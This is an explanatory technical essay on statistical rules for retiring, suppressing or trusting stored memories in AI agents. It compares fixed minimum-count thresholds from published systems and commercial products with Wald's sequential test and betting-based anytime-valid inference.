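# How much evidence an AI agent needs before it retires or trusts a stored memory

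## The decision and the two ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. By default the model keeps nothing between sessions, so it has to work out the same things again. The usual remedy is long-term memory. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a repository outside the model, from which the agent fetches relevant items before it acts.

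Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, distinguish episodic memory (what happened in a past task), semantic memory (stable facts, such as which version of Java a project uses) and procedural memory (how to carry out a recurring operation). A memory is a single stored item of any of these kinds. Their system captures the record of a finished task, extracts lessons from it, merges them with what it already holds, and stores the result. When a similar task arrives, the system retrieves the relevant memories and inserts them into the text that the model reads.

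Agents usually retrieve stored memories by similarity. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store each past task paired with what the agent did about it. One of them, EHRAgent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. For each new question, it finds the four stored questions with the closest wording and shows the model those four pairs as worked examples. The more the new question resembles the stored ones, the more the model's output resembles the stored outputs.

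That habit makes the quality of individual memories very important. With a fixed store of 100 correct examples, EHRAgent answered 16.89% of 2,392 questions correctly. When it also stored every new attempt, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 13.04%. When it stored only the attempts that matched the known answer, accuracy rose to 38.86%.

Checking memories before storing them is not enough, because a memory can pass the check and still mislead later. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent that once succeeded by editing the first row of a filtered table, and will edit the wrong row as soon as a table is sorted differently. In another example, an agent keeps retrieving a hint about an old version of a software interface for every task that looks similar. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because its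 text still looks relevant. A similarity search therefore cannot find the problem, but task results might.

### Logging the outcomes

To use those results, a system needs an evaluator that labels each finished task a success or a failure. The evaluator may be an automated test, a person or another language model. The system then credits the result to every memory the agent retrieved for the task. If an agent retrieves four memories and its code passes the tests, each memory gains one success, whether or not it helped. A memory's retrieval count is the number of tasks with a recorded outcome for which the agent retrieved it.

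Several systems keep a record of roughly this shape. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, store with each entry how often the model marked it helpful and how often harmful. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, log the successful uses and total uses of each skill, which is a stored procedure that the agent can call. *Reflect After Failure* (2026) uses a finer log, which records how many episodes called a skill, how many ran it without error, how many passed checks on the evidence and how many ended in a correct answer. This log distinguishes a skill that crashes from one that runs without error but gives wrong answers, whereas a plain tally of successes and failures would count both as failures.

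### Trust, suppress, delete or review

With a record in hand, the system (or its owner) can make a governance decision about a memory.

An agent trusts a memory when it uses it without checking it against fresh reasoning or a fresh lookup. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, instead checks what it remembers about a code repository. Copilot Memory stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and Copilot compares these with the current code before using the fact. Skipping this check would save work, but Copilot could then use a fact that the current code no longer supports.

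Suppressing a memory keeps it in the store but excludes it from normal retrieval. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that hides "deprecated" skills from planning without erasing them. Commercial products also distinguish suppression from deletion, sometimes in ways that could surprise users. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, and users have to delete it permanently in the account or repository settings.

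Deletion removes the memory from the store, but whether its content can be recovered depends on the underlying storage. On Anthropic's platform for Claude agents, every change to a memory adds an immutable version to its history, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire* says that these versions remain after the memory is deleted, but each is guaranteed only for a minimum period after it is written, and only while the store exists. An owner who deletes a recently written memory therefore has some time to recover the content, but recovery isn't guaranteed for an old one. The clean-up process in Anthropic's *Dreams* is safer still because it writes a new, reorganised store and leaves the old one untouched, so the owner can discard the new one.

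The remaining option is to send the memory for review by a person or a second automated check. Wang and colleagues do this before a memory becomes active. When their evaluator's score for a task falls in an uncertain band, or its criteria give conflicting results, it scores the task again, focusing first on evidence and then on risk. Review leaves the decision open, but it takes a person's attention or computing time.

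Suppression is hard to reverse in practice, even though only true deletion is irreversible in principle. A memory that the agent never retrieves collects no new outcomes, so the log never gains evidence for restoring it. In *Reflect After Failure*, a skill that the agent did not call keeps its previous status, so a suspended skill that drops out of use stays suspended until something else intervenes. An owner can withdraw trust at any time, but by then the agent may have copied the error into new memories, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation.

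### Why one ratio is not enough

Summarizing a memory's record by its success rate leaves out the amount of evidence. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) compares two memories that each have a success rate of 0.80, one with 80 successes and 20 failures, the other with 8 successes and 2 failures. A system that stores only the rate cannot tell them apart, although the first has ten times as much evidence.

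The binomial model makes the difference precise. Suppose that each time the agent uses a given memory, the task succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the other times. The memory then behaves like a biased coin, and the chance of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ uses is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

We don't know $p$, because the log contains only $k$ and $n$. The observed rate $k/n$ will differ from $p$ by chance, and this difference is called sampling error. Its typical size is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which at $p = 0.8$ is about 0.13 for ten uses and 0.04 for a hundred. Because of the square root, ten times the evidence reduces the error only by a factor of about three.

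If tasks succeed half the time with a mediocre memory in use, it will show 8 or more successes in 10 about once in 18 tries, and 80 or more in 100 less than once in a billion. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around an observed rate, gives about 0.49 to 0.94 for 8 in 10, which is compatible with a true success rate of one half, and 0.71 to 0.87 for 80 in 100, which is not (at 95% confidence).

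Zhang and colleagues use the lower end of this interval in their robot system. One of its skills, grasping an object from above and lifting it, had succeeded in 5 of 12 uses, a raw rate of 0.42. The Wilson lower bound was 0.19, and the system used this lower figure to estimate how hard a new practice task would be.

The model simplifies real logs, where $p$ changes as facts change and the uses may not be independent. In *Reflect After Failure*, for example, the same episode can count again in a later round of updates, so the accumulated totals can exceed the number of distinct tasks. Forty logged results from ten tasks provide much less evidence than forty results from separate tasks.

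### False retirement, wrongful trust and delay

Retiring a memory means taking it out of use, by suppressing or deleting it. False retirement happens when the system retires a useful memory after unlucky early results. Wrongful trust happens when a memory that does harm, or no good, has lucky early results and the system stops checking it.

The robot system can illustrate both mistakes. It promotes a skill to "verified", which puts it ahead of others in planning, after at least three uses with a success rate of 0.5 or more. A skill that really works only 30% of the time has a 22% chance of meeting that standard at its third use. The system hides a skill after at least ten uses with a success rate of 0.2 or less. A skill that really works half the time has about a 5% chance of having a rate that low after its first ten uses. Zhang and colleagues require more evidence to hide a skill than to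 promote it, which amounts to a choice, intended or not, about which mistake matters more.

Waiting for more results reduces the risk of both mistakes, but the agent may keep using a bad memory while it waits. Detection delay is the number of uses between a memory going bad and its retirement.

Suppose that tasks succeed 70% of the time when the agent uses a good memory and 30% of the time when it uses a bad one. The system collects a batch of results, trusts the memory if most are successes, retires it if most are failures, and otherwise starts a new batch. The table shows the delay for a memory that turns from good to bad just as a batch begins, and its last column shows how many failures a good memory would have avoided during that delay.

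| Results per batch | False retirement, per batch | Wrongful trust, per batch | Average detection delay | Extra failures during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 6 uses | 2.4 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12 uses | 4.8 |
| 21 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 22 uses | 8.6 |

Going from 5 results to 21 cuts both kinds of error to about a sixth and makes the delay between three and four times as long. (The percentages are for one batch. A memory that faces a verdict every few uses runs the risk again each time.)

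The error rate also depends heavily on how far apart the success rates of good and bad memories are. If they are 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30%, a batch of 21 results has an error rate of 17%, slightly worse than a batch of 5 at the original rates. So nobody can say how many results are enough without first deciding how large a difference matters.

A long record of success can also delay retirement. Suppose a system retires a memory when its lifetime success rate falls below one half. A memory with 8 successes in 10 uses would be retired after 7 straight failures, while one with 80 successes in 100 uses would take 61.

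### How many retrievals are enough

Simsek came close to this question but did not answer it. Simsek's measure, Memory Worth, is essentially the success rate described above, with an optional weight for how much each memory influenced the result. Simsek proved that it converges with probability one to the true chance of success on tasks where the agent retrieves the memory, under several conditions, including that the mix of tasks stays stable and the agent keeps retrieving the memory.

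This result holds in the limit, and a developer with nine logged outcomes is far from it. Simsek acknowledges that the theorem doesn't establish how many retrievals make a decision reliable, and leaves a finite-sample bound for future work. In Simsek's scheme, a memory below a minimum count is "uncertain" and the system should leave it alone, but someone has to choose that minimum by hand.

There are four broad ways to decide how much evidence is enough. The simplest is to set a fixed count. For example, the deletion rule from Xiong and colleagues can remove a memory only after the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times.

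A developer can instead fix an error rate, such as a 5% chance of false retirement, and let the count vary. The agent then quickly retires a memory that fails nearly every time and takes longer to judge a borderline one.

Alternatively, the system can estimate how useful each memory is, and how uncertain that estimate is, then weigh this against the harm of being wrong. *Memory as Belief* (2026) represents a memory's usefulness as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates that can be broad or narrow depending on the evidence. Tang and colleagues use a much simpler version. They add one success and one failure to every record before computing the rate, which turns 8 in 10 into 0.75 and 80 in 100 into 0.79. With either method, somebody still has to decide how harmful it is to lose a good memory or keep a bad one.

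The last approach is to collect better evidence than logged counts, for instance by running the same task with and without the memory. Logged counts can mislead because a useless memory will build up an excellent record if the agent always retrieves it alongside a good one, and a useful memory will build up a poor record if it comes up only on hard tasks. More retrievals of the same kind don't correct these errors.

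## The case for a fixed minimum count

Under a fixed minimum count, the system makes no decision about a memory until the agent has retrieved it a set number of times. It then compares the memory's success rate with a value threshold.

With a fixed minimum count, the system stores two numbers per memory and makes one comparison, with no extra calls to a language model. Decisions are also easy to audit. If the rule is "at least 10 retrievals and a success rate below 0.40" and the log contains 3 successes in 10 retrievals, anyone can confirm that the system followed its rule. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes its own skills and retires them by this kind of rule. The agent records every attempt in an append-only log. It never deletes a retired skill and only changes its status flag, so the evidence is still there if someone wants to reinstate the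 skill.

A fixed minimum count helps new memories most. Suppose tasks succeed 70% of the time when the agent uses a certain memory. If the system retires any memory with a success rate below one half and has no minimum, it has a 30% chance of retiring this one after its first use. Xiong and colleagues give a similar reason for their own minimum, but they call the problem estimation bias when it is noise. The average of two results is unbiased but usually far from the true success rate.

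### Memory Worth

Simsek's Memory Worth is a good example to work through, because the paper includes a definition, a theorem and experiments. When the agent retrieves a set of memories for a task, it gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They can be equal, or they can follow the retrieval score. Let $S(m)$ be the total weight that memory $m$ has collected in tasks that succeeded, and $F(m)$ the total from tasks that failed. Then

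$$MW(m) = \frac{S(m)}{S(m) + F(m)}.$$

A memory that the agent has never retrieved gets a Memory Worth of 0.5. If the agent always retrieves the same number of memories and weights them equally, Memory Worth is the success rate.

Simsek measures the amount of evidence with the sum $V(m) = S(m) + F(m)$ and uses it to sort memories into four classes. In the experiments, the minimum count is 10 and the value thresholds are 0.40 and 0.60.

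| Class | Condition | What Simsek suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | $V$ below 10 | Don't retire it; fall back on a default value or the average of all memories |
| Low-value | $V$ at least 10, $MW$ below 0.40 | Consider suppressing or retiring it, possibly after human review |
| Mixed-outcome | $V$ at least 10, $MW$ from 0.40 to 0.60 | Look at the results for each type of task before acting |
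| High-value | $V$ at least 10, $MW$ above 0.60 | Consider retrieving it more readily |

Without the minimum count, an untested memory and one with truly mixed results could both land in the "mixed-outcome" class.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $p^+$ be the chance of success on tasks where the agent retrieves the memory. Simsek's proof that Memory Worth converges to $p^+$ assumes six conditions, which in words are:

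- The joint pattern of retrievals and outcomes stays the same over time.
- On every task the agent has at least some fixed chance of retrieving the memory, whatever happened before.
- Given the history so far, whether the agent retrieves the memory is independent of whether the task succeeds.
- Every outcome is either a success or a failure.
- A retrieved memory always gets at least some minimum weight.
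- Whenever the agent retrieves the memory, the chance of success is $p^+$, regardless of history.

The proof uses the gap between the credit a memory receives at each retrieval and the expected credit. Under the last condition, this gap is zero on average, so positive and negative gaps tend to cancel as they accumulate. The total weight grows without limit because the agent keeps retrieving the memory. The accumulated gap divided by the total weight therefore shrinks to zero.

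Read literally, the independence condition rules out any memory that affects success, since success would have to be equally likely whether or not the agent retrieved it. The argument doesn't need this condition, at least for equal weights, because the last condition already makes the gaps average zero. The condition about continued retrieval matters more in practice. A system that suppresses a memory violates this condition for that memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to memories the system has already suppressed.

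Simsek left open how many retrievals make a decision reliable. This is hard to determine because the total weight is random and may depend on earlier results. But if the weights are equal, the count is fixed in advance, and the chance of success is $p^+$ at every retrieval regardless of history, the outcomes behave like flips of a single coin, and the binomial formula gives the exact error rate. That leaves choosing acceptable error rates and considering whether the conditions hold.

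### Experiment 1

Simsek tested Memory Worth in a simulation with 100 memories, each with a true utility drawn at random between 0 and 1. In every episode the agent retrieved 8 memories at random, and the chance of success was their average utility plus noise. Simsek compared the ranking by Memory Worth with the ranking by true utility, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

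Over 20 runs, the correlation averaged 0.66 after 2,000 episodes, 0.81 after 5,000 and 0.89 after 10,000. A control that never updated its scores stayed at zero. The choice of weights hardly mattered, since even weights proportional to the true utilities reached only 0.90.

These are good results, but they depend on far more than ten retrievals. Each memory had an 8% chance of retrieval per episode, so the average memory reached its tenth retrieval around episode 125 and had about 160 by episode 2,000 and about 800 by episode 10,000.

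We can estimate how good the ranking would have been at that point. A memory accounts for one eighth of the average that determines success, and the other seven average about 0.5. So a worthless memory has a true success rate of about 0.44, and a perfect one about 0.56. The standard deviation of these true rates is about 0.036, while the sampling error after $n$ retrievals is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The correlation between observed and true rates should then be roughly

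$$\rho \approx \frac{0.036}{\sqrt{0.036^2 + 0.25/n}}.$$

For 160, 400 and 800 retrievals, this gives 0.67, 0.82 and 0.90, very close to what Simsek found. For 10 retrievals, the minimum count used in the experiment, it gives 0.22, so the ranking would have been mostly noise.

The thresholds don't fit this simulation well either. In a typical run no memory has a true success rate below 0.40, yet with equal weights the system labeled about 2 memories in 100 as low-value. Simsek leaves open whether such labels reflect real differences in quality. Sampling error, plus some runs in which the whole pool happened to be poor, could explain most of the labels.

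This setting is hard for the rule because each memory has so little influence on the outcome. Ten retrievals would provide more evidence about a memory if that memory alone could determine whether a task succeeds.

### Ten retrievals or eighty

Simsek's definition is easy to implement incorrectly because it makes the evidence total $V$ a sum of weights, while the description of the experiment gives the minimum as 10 retrievals. If the agent retrieves 8 memories at a time and gives each a weight of 1/8, one retrieval adds only 1/8 to $V$. $V$ then takes 80 retrievals to reach 10, or about 1,000 episodes in Experiment 1.

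The number of retrievals an agent waits for before judging a memory strongly affects whether it keeps a bad one. Suppose a memory has a true success rate of 30%, and the agent retires memories whose observed success rate is below 40%. If the agent judges the memory after 10 retrievals, it has about a 35% chance of keeping it. After 80 retrievals, that chance falls to about 4%, but the agent has used the bad memory 70 more times by then.

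Unequal weights make the total even harder to interpret. Suppose a memory has a weight of 0.9 in one task and 0.1 in each of nine others. The weights sum to 1.8, and one task contributes half of that. A standard formula for the effective number of observations, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 3.6, although the agent retrieved the memory ten times. The easy fix is to store the plain number of retrievals as well and apply the minimum to that.

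### Exact error rates

The table gives the chance of each verdict for a memory with a known true success rate, assuming that the system judges it once, exactly at the minimum count. (Repeated checks raise the risk of false retirement.)

| True success rate | Retired: 10 retrievals, below 0.40 | High-value: 10 retrievals, above 0.60 | Retired: 5 retrievals, below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 1.1% | 84% |
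| 40% | 38% | 5.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 38% | 32% |
| 70% | 1.1% | 65% | 16% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 88% | 5.8% |

The rule with a minimum of 10 rarely retires a memory that succeeds 70% of the time, and it retires about one in eighteen of those that succeed 60% of the time. The tradeoff is that it misses 35% of the bad memories in the top row. The rule with a minimum of 5 catches more of those, but it also retires 16% of the memories that succeed 70% of the time.

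How much this matters depends on the mix of memories in the store. When most are good, even a modest error rate per memory causes many false retirements. Suppose a store holds 900 memories with a true rate of 70% and 100 with a true rate of 30%. The 10-retrieval rule retires about 65 of the bad memories and 10 of the good ones. The 5-retrieval rule retires about 84 bad ones and 147 good ones, so most of the memories it removes were worth keeping.

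Small counts also make the exact wording of the rule matter more. Ten retrievals allow only eleven possible success rates, and one of them is exactly 0.40. A developer could easily switch, without noticing, from retiring memories below 0.40 to retiring those at or below it. That change raises the chance of retiring a memory that succeeds 70% of the time from 1.1% to 4.7%, and lowers the chance of keeping one that succeeds 30% of the time from 35% to 15%.

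### Working backwards from a margin of error

So far the count came first and the error rate followed from it. Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer go the other way. It applies to the average of $n$ independent observations that each lie between 0 and 1, and it limits the chance that the observed rate $\hat{p}$ falls below the true rate $p$ by a margin $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(\hat{p} \le p - \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

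To keep this chance at or below $\alpha$, set the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a margin of 0.10 requires 150 observations and a margin of 0.20 requires 38. For example, if the system retires memories at or below 0.50, 150 retrievals are enough to protect memories with a true rate of 0.60 or more, and 38 are enough to protect those at 0.70 or more. Halving the margin quadruples the count. Making the error rate stricter increases it much less. At a margin of 0.10, cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth, 0.005, raises the count from 150 to 265.

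These counts are conservative, so the real error rate is lower than the target. The inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, and it isn't tight even for those with the largest variance. After 150 retrievals, a memory with a true rate of 70% shows a rate of 60% or less about 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% target. About 70 retrievals would meet the target for that memory. When outcomes are pass or fail, it makes more sense to compute the binomial probabilities directly. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the evaluator gives partial credit, because it needs only the range of the scores.

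The safety margin disappears if the observations aren't independent, for instance because the agent keeps repeating the same task. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect while measuring whether models could manage without particular skills. Testing each skill on three tasks, with one run per task, put 11.4% of skills on the wrong side of the threshold. Running one task three times misclassified 16.1%, and running that task nine times still misclassified 15.2%. Whether to trust a logged success rate is a slightly different question, but the same reasoning applies, so a minimum count should count distinct tasks as far as possible.

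### Minimum counts in published systems

Published rules differ widely. The table lists several that specify both a minimum count and a threshold, along with the errors each would cause when it first allows a memory to be retired. It includes the previous section's rule for hiding robot skills.

| Rule | Minimum count | Retires when success rate is | Loses a 70% memory | Misses a 30% memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
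| Xiong and colleagues, network intrusion agent | 5 | below 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| Xiong and colleagues, health records, strict evaluator | 5 | 0.70 or less | 47% | 3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, health records, coarse evaluator | 5 | 0.30 or less | 3% | 47% |
| Simsek | 10 | below 0.40 | 1% | 35% |
| Robot skills | 10 | 0.20 or less | 0.2% | 62% |
| *Library Drift* | 100 | 0.45 or less | almost never | under 0.1% |

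Xiong and colleagues used the same minimum of 5 throughout, yet the chance of losing a 70% memory ranges from 3% to 47% depending on the threshold. A minimum count alone is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a rule is. For their driving agent, they used a continuous measure instead, deleting a memory after at least 5 retrievals if the planned path was, on average, too far from the correct one. The deletion rule improved accuracy for all three agents when the evaluator was strict, so a rule that makes many mistakes about individual memories can still help overall.

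The minimum of 100 comes from *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the *Ratchet* work. The agent solves programming problems using skills it wrote after past failures. To compute a skill's net score, it subtracts failures from successes and divides by the number of trials. It retires the skill if, after at least 100 trials, the score is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less.

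The researchers ran the agent for 100 rounds on problems that the underlying model often failed. The share of held-out problems it solved rose by 33 percentage points between the first ten rounds and the last ten. They then lowered the minimum to 20 trials and raised the threshold to a net score of zero. With these settings, that share ended about 2 points lower than it began. Only 2 skills were still active at the end, compared with 50 under the original settings.

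Zhang and colleagues conclude that acting on too little evidence does active harm. The loss of the 33-point gain is convincing, but the 2-point decline is less so, since they measured it on 40 problems in three runs. More importantly, they changed the count and the threshold together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the harm. The table below gives some idea, using the binomial formula to calculate the chance that a skill is retired at the first check, depending on its true success rate.

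| Rule | 50% skill | 60% skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, net score −0.10 or lower (original) | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20 trials, net score −0.10 or lower | 41% | 13% |
| 100 trials, net score 0 or lower | 54% | 3% |
| 20 trials, net score 0 or lower (as tested) | 59% | 24% |

Most of the added risk of retirement comes from the smaller count for a skill that succeeds 60% of the time, and from the stricter threshold for a 50% skill. A 50% skill may be well worth keeping, because the model solved only about 26% of the test problems without any skills. Even the original rule would retire a skill with a 40% success rate 87% of the time, although 40% could be a big improvement on these problems.

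Zhang and colleagues justify the count of 100 with Hoeffding's inequality. Allowing each skill a 0.1% chance of error in either direction, they calculate a margin of error of 0.20 for 100 trials and 0.44 for 20. That version of the formula applies to quantities between 0 and 1, but their net score runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the margins to 0.39 and 0.87. They also derive a guarantee that skills can't reduce the expected success rate by more than 0.35. They acknowledge that this guarantee is loose, and in this experiment the starting rate was about 0.26, so it couldn't have fallen that far anyway. The choice of 100 therefore rests more on its having worked than on the mathematics.

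A limit on the size of the store can also force skills out before they reach a minimum count. Their agent holds at most 50 active skills and makes room for a new one by evicting the skill with the lowest score, apparently however few trials that skill has had. If the agent used a skill in 73% of the roughly 10,000 attempts in a full run, as it did on the held-out problems, no more than 73 skills can have reached 100 trials. Yet 89 skills had left the active set by the end, so the limit must have forced some out before they reached 100. TrackRL, the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), avoids this problem by giving new skills an incubation period and letting the library exceed its limit when the only alternative is to evict skills that are still incubating.

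Some rules have no minimum. Wang and colleagues compare published retirement rules and list two, SKILL0 and SKILLC, with no safeguard against thin evidence. Both withdraw skills during training to teach the model to do without them, which makes a hasty withdrawal less worrying than it would be in a permanent store. SLIM, another training method in the comparison, requires some exposure to a skill and some patience before withdrawing it.

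### What shipped products do

The rules documented for commercial memory products mostly depend on age, recent use or the number of items, not on whether tasks succeeded.

GitHub deletes a Copilot memory after 28 days without use, and the 28 days may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks the memory and uses it. VS Code's documentation describes something closer to an outcome count, in which the agent can upvote a memory it has verified and downvote one that is out of date. But it doesn't give a number of downvotes that triggers deletion.

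OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that can limit the age of memories, their number, or both. When there are too many, it deletes those that have gone longest without an update. Retrieving a memory doesn't count as an update, so a fact that the agent uses every day can be deleted because nobody has needed to change it. Owners can protect memories by pinning them, and may want to do so before setting a limit, because it also applies to existing memories. Capping a store of 10,000 sessions at 100 deletes 9,900 of them.

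In one example from Redis's documentation, the server deletes memories that are more than 30 days old and have been inactive for more than 7 days, and deletes any memory after 360 days. Redis can also keep only a set number of the most recently accessed memories. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* offers automatic expiry after a set time, and AWS's *Memory* requires developers to choose an expiry period of 1 to 365 days for stored events.

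Rules that retire memories after a period of inactivity are predictable and limit storage. They also need no evaluator, which helps when nobody can reliably tell whether a task succeeded. But they may keep a wrong memory indefinitely because the agent uses it constantly, and retire a correct one that matters only twice a year.

A memory can also expire before it reaches the minimum count. SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation* describes a system that, by default, withdraws facts learned in conversation after 7 days but keeps them in the history. The system records how often the agent accesses each fact, but these counts don't currently affect the fact's importance score. If a developer added Simsek's rule, it would apply to such a fact only if the agent retrieved the fact ten times within a week.

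## The case for a fixed error rate and a variable count

The error rates in the last section apply to a system that judges each memory once, at the minimum count. A real system is more likely to compare the success rate with the threshold after every retrieval, so one unlucky stretch at any time can retire a memory. The table compares a single check with checks that continue for as long as the agent uses the memory, using the rule "at least 10 retrievals and a success rate below 0.40".

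| True success rate | Chance of retirement at the 10th retrieval | Chance of retirement at the 10th or any later retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 45% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 70% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Repeated checks also cause wrongful trust. If a skill works 30% of the time, the robot system from the first section has a 22% chance of promoting it at its third use and a 43% chance of promoting it at some point. It will eventually promote any skill that works exactly half the time.

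A sequential test avoids this problem because its error rate covers the whole series of checks.

### How repeated checks add up

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the chance of a false rejection. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and tests after every flip whether it is fair, using a conventional test with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection each time. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces their figures for the chance of at least one false rejection, for coin flips and for normally distributed measurements.

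| Observations, with a test after each | Coin flips | Normal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The figures for coins start low because a two-sided 5% test can't reject within the first five flips, even if all five are heads. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) roughly reproduced these figures and extended them to 150 flips, where the error rate reached 26%.

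With no limit on the number of checks, a false rejection is certain. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. In a later survey of over 2,000 psychologists, which the paper also cites, 56% admitted to looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

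Making each check stricter can keep the overall error rate at 5%, but only if the number of checks is fixed in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an example from McPherson (1974) in which ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% per check brings it back to 5%. This doesn't work for a memory in regular use, because the number of checks has no set limit.

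### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a test that needs no fixed number of checks. It compares two hypotheses. In our case, the memory is either bad, so that tasks succeed with probability $p_0$ when the agent uses it, or good, so that they succeed with a higher probability $p_1$. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed results are if the memory is good than if it is bad. After $k$ successes in $n$ uses it equals

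$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each success multiplies the ratio by a number above 1, and each failure by a number below 1. The system trusts the memory once the ratio reaches an upper limit $A$, rejects it once the ratio falls to a lower limit $B$, and otherwise waits for another result.

We can find the upper limit as follows:

1. Take any sequence of results that ends in trust. Its ratio is at least $A$, so it is at least $A$ times as probable for a good memory as for a bad one.
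2. Add up the probabilities of all such sequences. The total chance of trust is at least $A$ times as high for a good memory as for a bad one.
3. The chance of trusting a good memory can't exceed 1, so the chance of trusting a bad one is at most $1/A$.

For a 5% error rate, $A = 20$. The argument covers sequences of every length, so it doesn't matter how often the system checks.

The same reasoning in the other direction gives the lower limit. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of trusting a bad memory and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one, Wald's limits are approximately

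$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both error rates at 5%, these are 19 and 1/19.

### A worked trust decision

Suppose the owner calls a memory bad if it is 50% reliable and good if it is 80% reliable, and accepts a 5% chance of trusting a bad one. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio of good to bad by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, so the system keeps a score that starts at zero. A success adds 0.470 (the natural logarithm of 1.6), and a failure subtracts 0.916. The system trusts the memory when the score reaches 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20 (1/0.05).

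There is no need for a lower limit here. A memory that never reaches 2.996 just stays in use with the usual checks.

| Failures so far | Successes needed | Total uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 |

A failure cancels almost two successes, so each one delays trust by three uses. A good memory gains 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 per use on average, and dividing 2.996 by this gives about 16 uses. (The exact average is closer to 17, because the score usually jumps a little past the limit. More than half of good memories get there within 13 uses.)

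A fixed count needs more evidence on average than a variable one for the same error rates. To keep both error rates at or below 5% with a single check, the system has to wait for 28 retrievals and trust the memory if at least 19 were successes. With both of Wald's limits, his approximate formula gives an average of 14 retrievals for a good memory and 12 for a bad one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer retrievals on average than Wald's, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

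That result applies only when one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. A memory that is 70% reliable gains only 0.054 per use, so it needs about 55 uses before the agent trusts it.

### Betting on a memory

Wald's test can also be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with \$1 and, before each task, bets 60% of their money at even odds that the task will succeed. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. The likelihood ratio changes by the same factors, so the gambler's wealth always equals the ratio.

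If the memory really is 50% reliable, every bet is fair, and the gambler's average wealth stays at \$1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is then at most 1 in 20. If a gambler who planned to stop at \$20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average wealth would exceed \$1, which is impossible with fair bets. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler version of the inequality, in which the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

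A gambler who reaches \$20 has therefore either been very lucky or found a memory that is better than 50% reliable. Ramdas and colleagues build a general theory of testing on this idea. The payoff of a \$1 bet is an e-value, a quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The system can check the gambler's wealth at any time, stop for any reason, or resume after stopping, and the 5% limit still holds.

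The betting argument also makes weaker assumptions about the data than the coin model does. A memory's success rate can vary from task to task, as long as the chance of success never exceeds 50% given everything that has happened so far. But repeating the same task is as much of a problem as it is for a fixed count, because the gambler can keep winning on a task where the memory happens to work.

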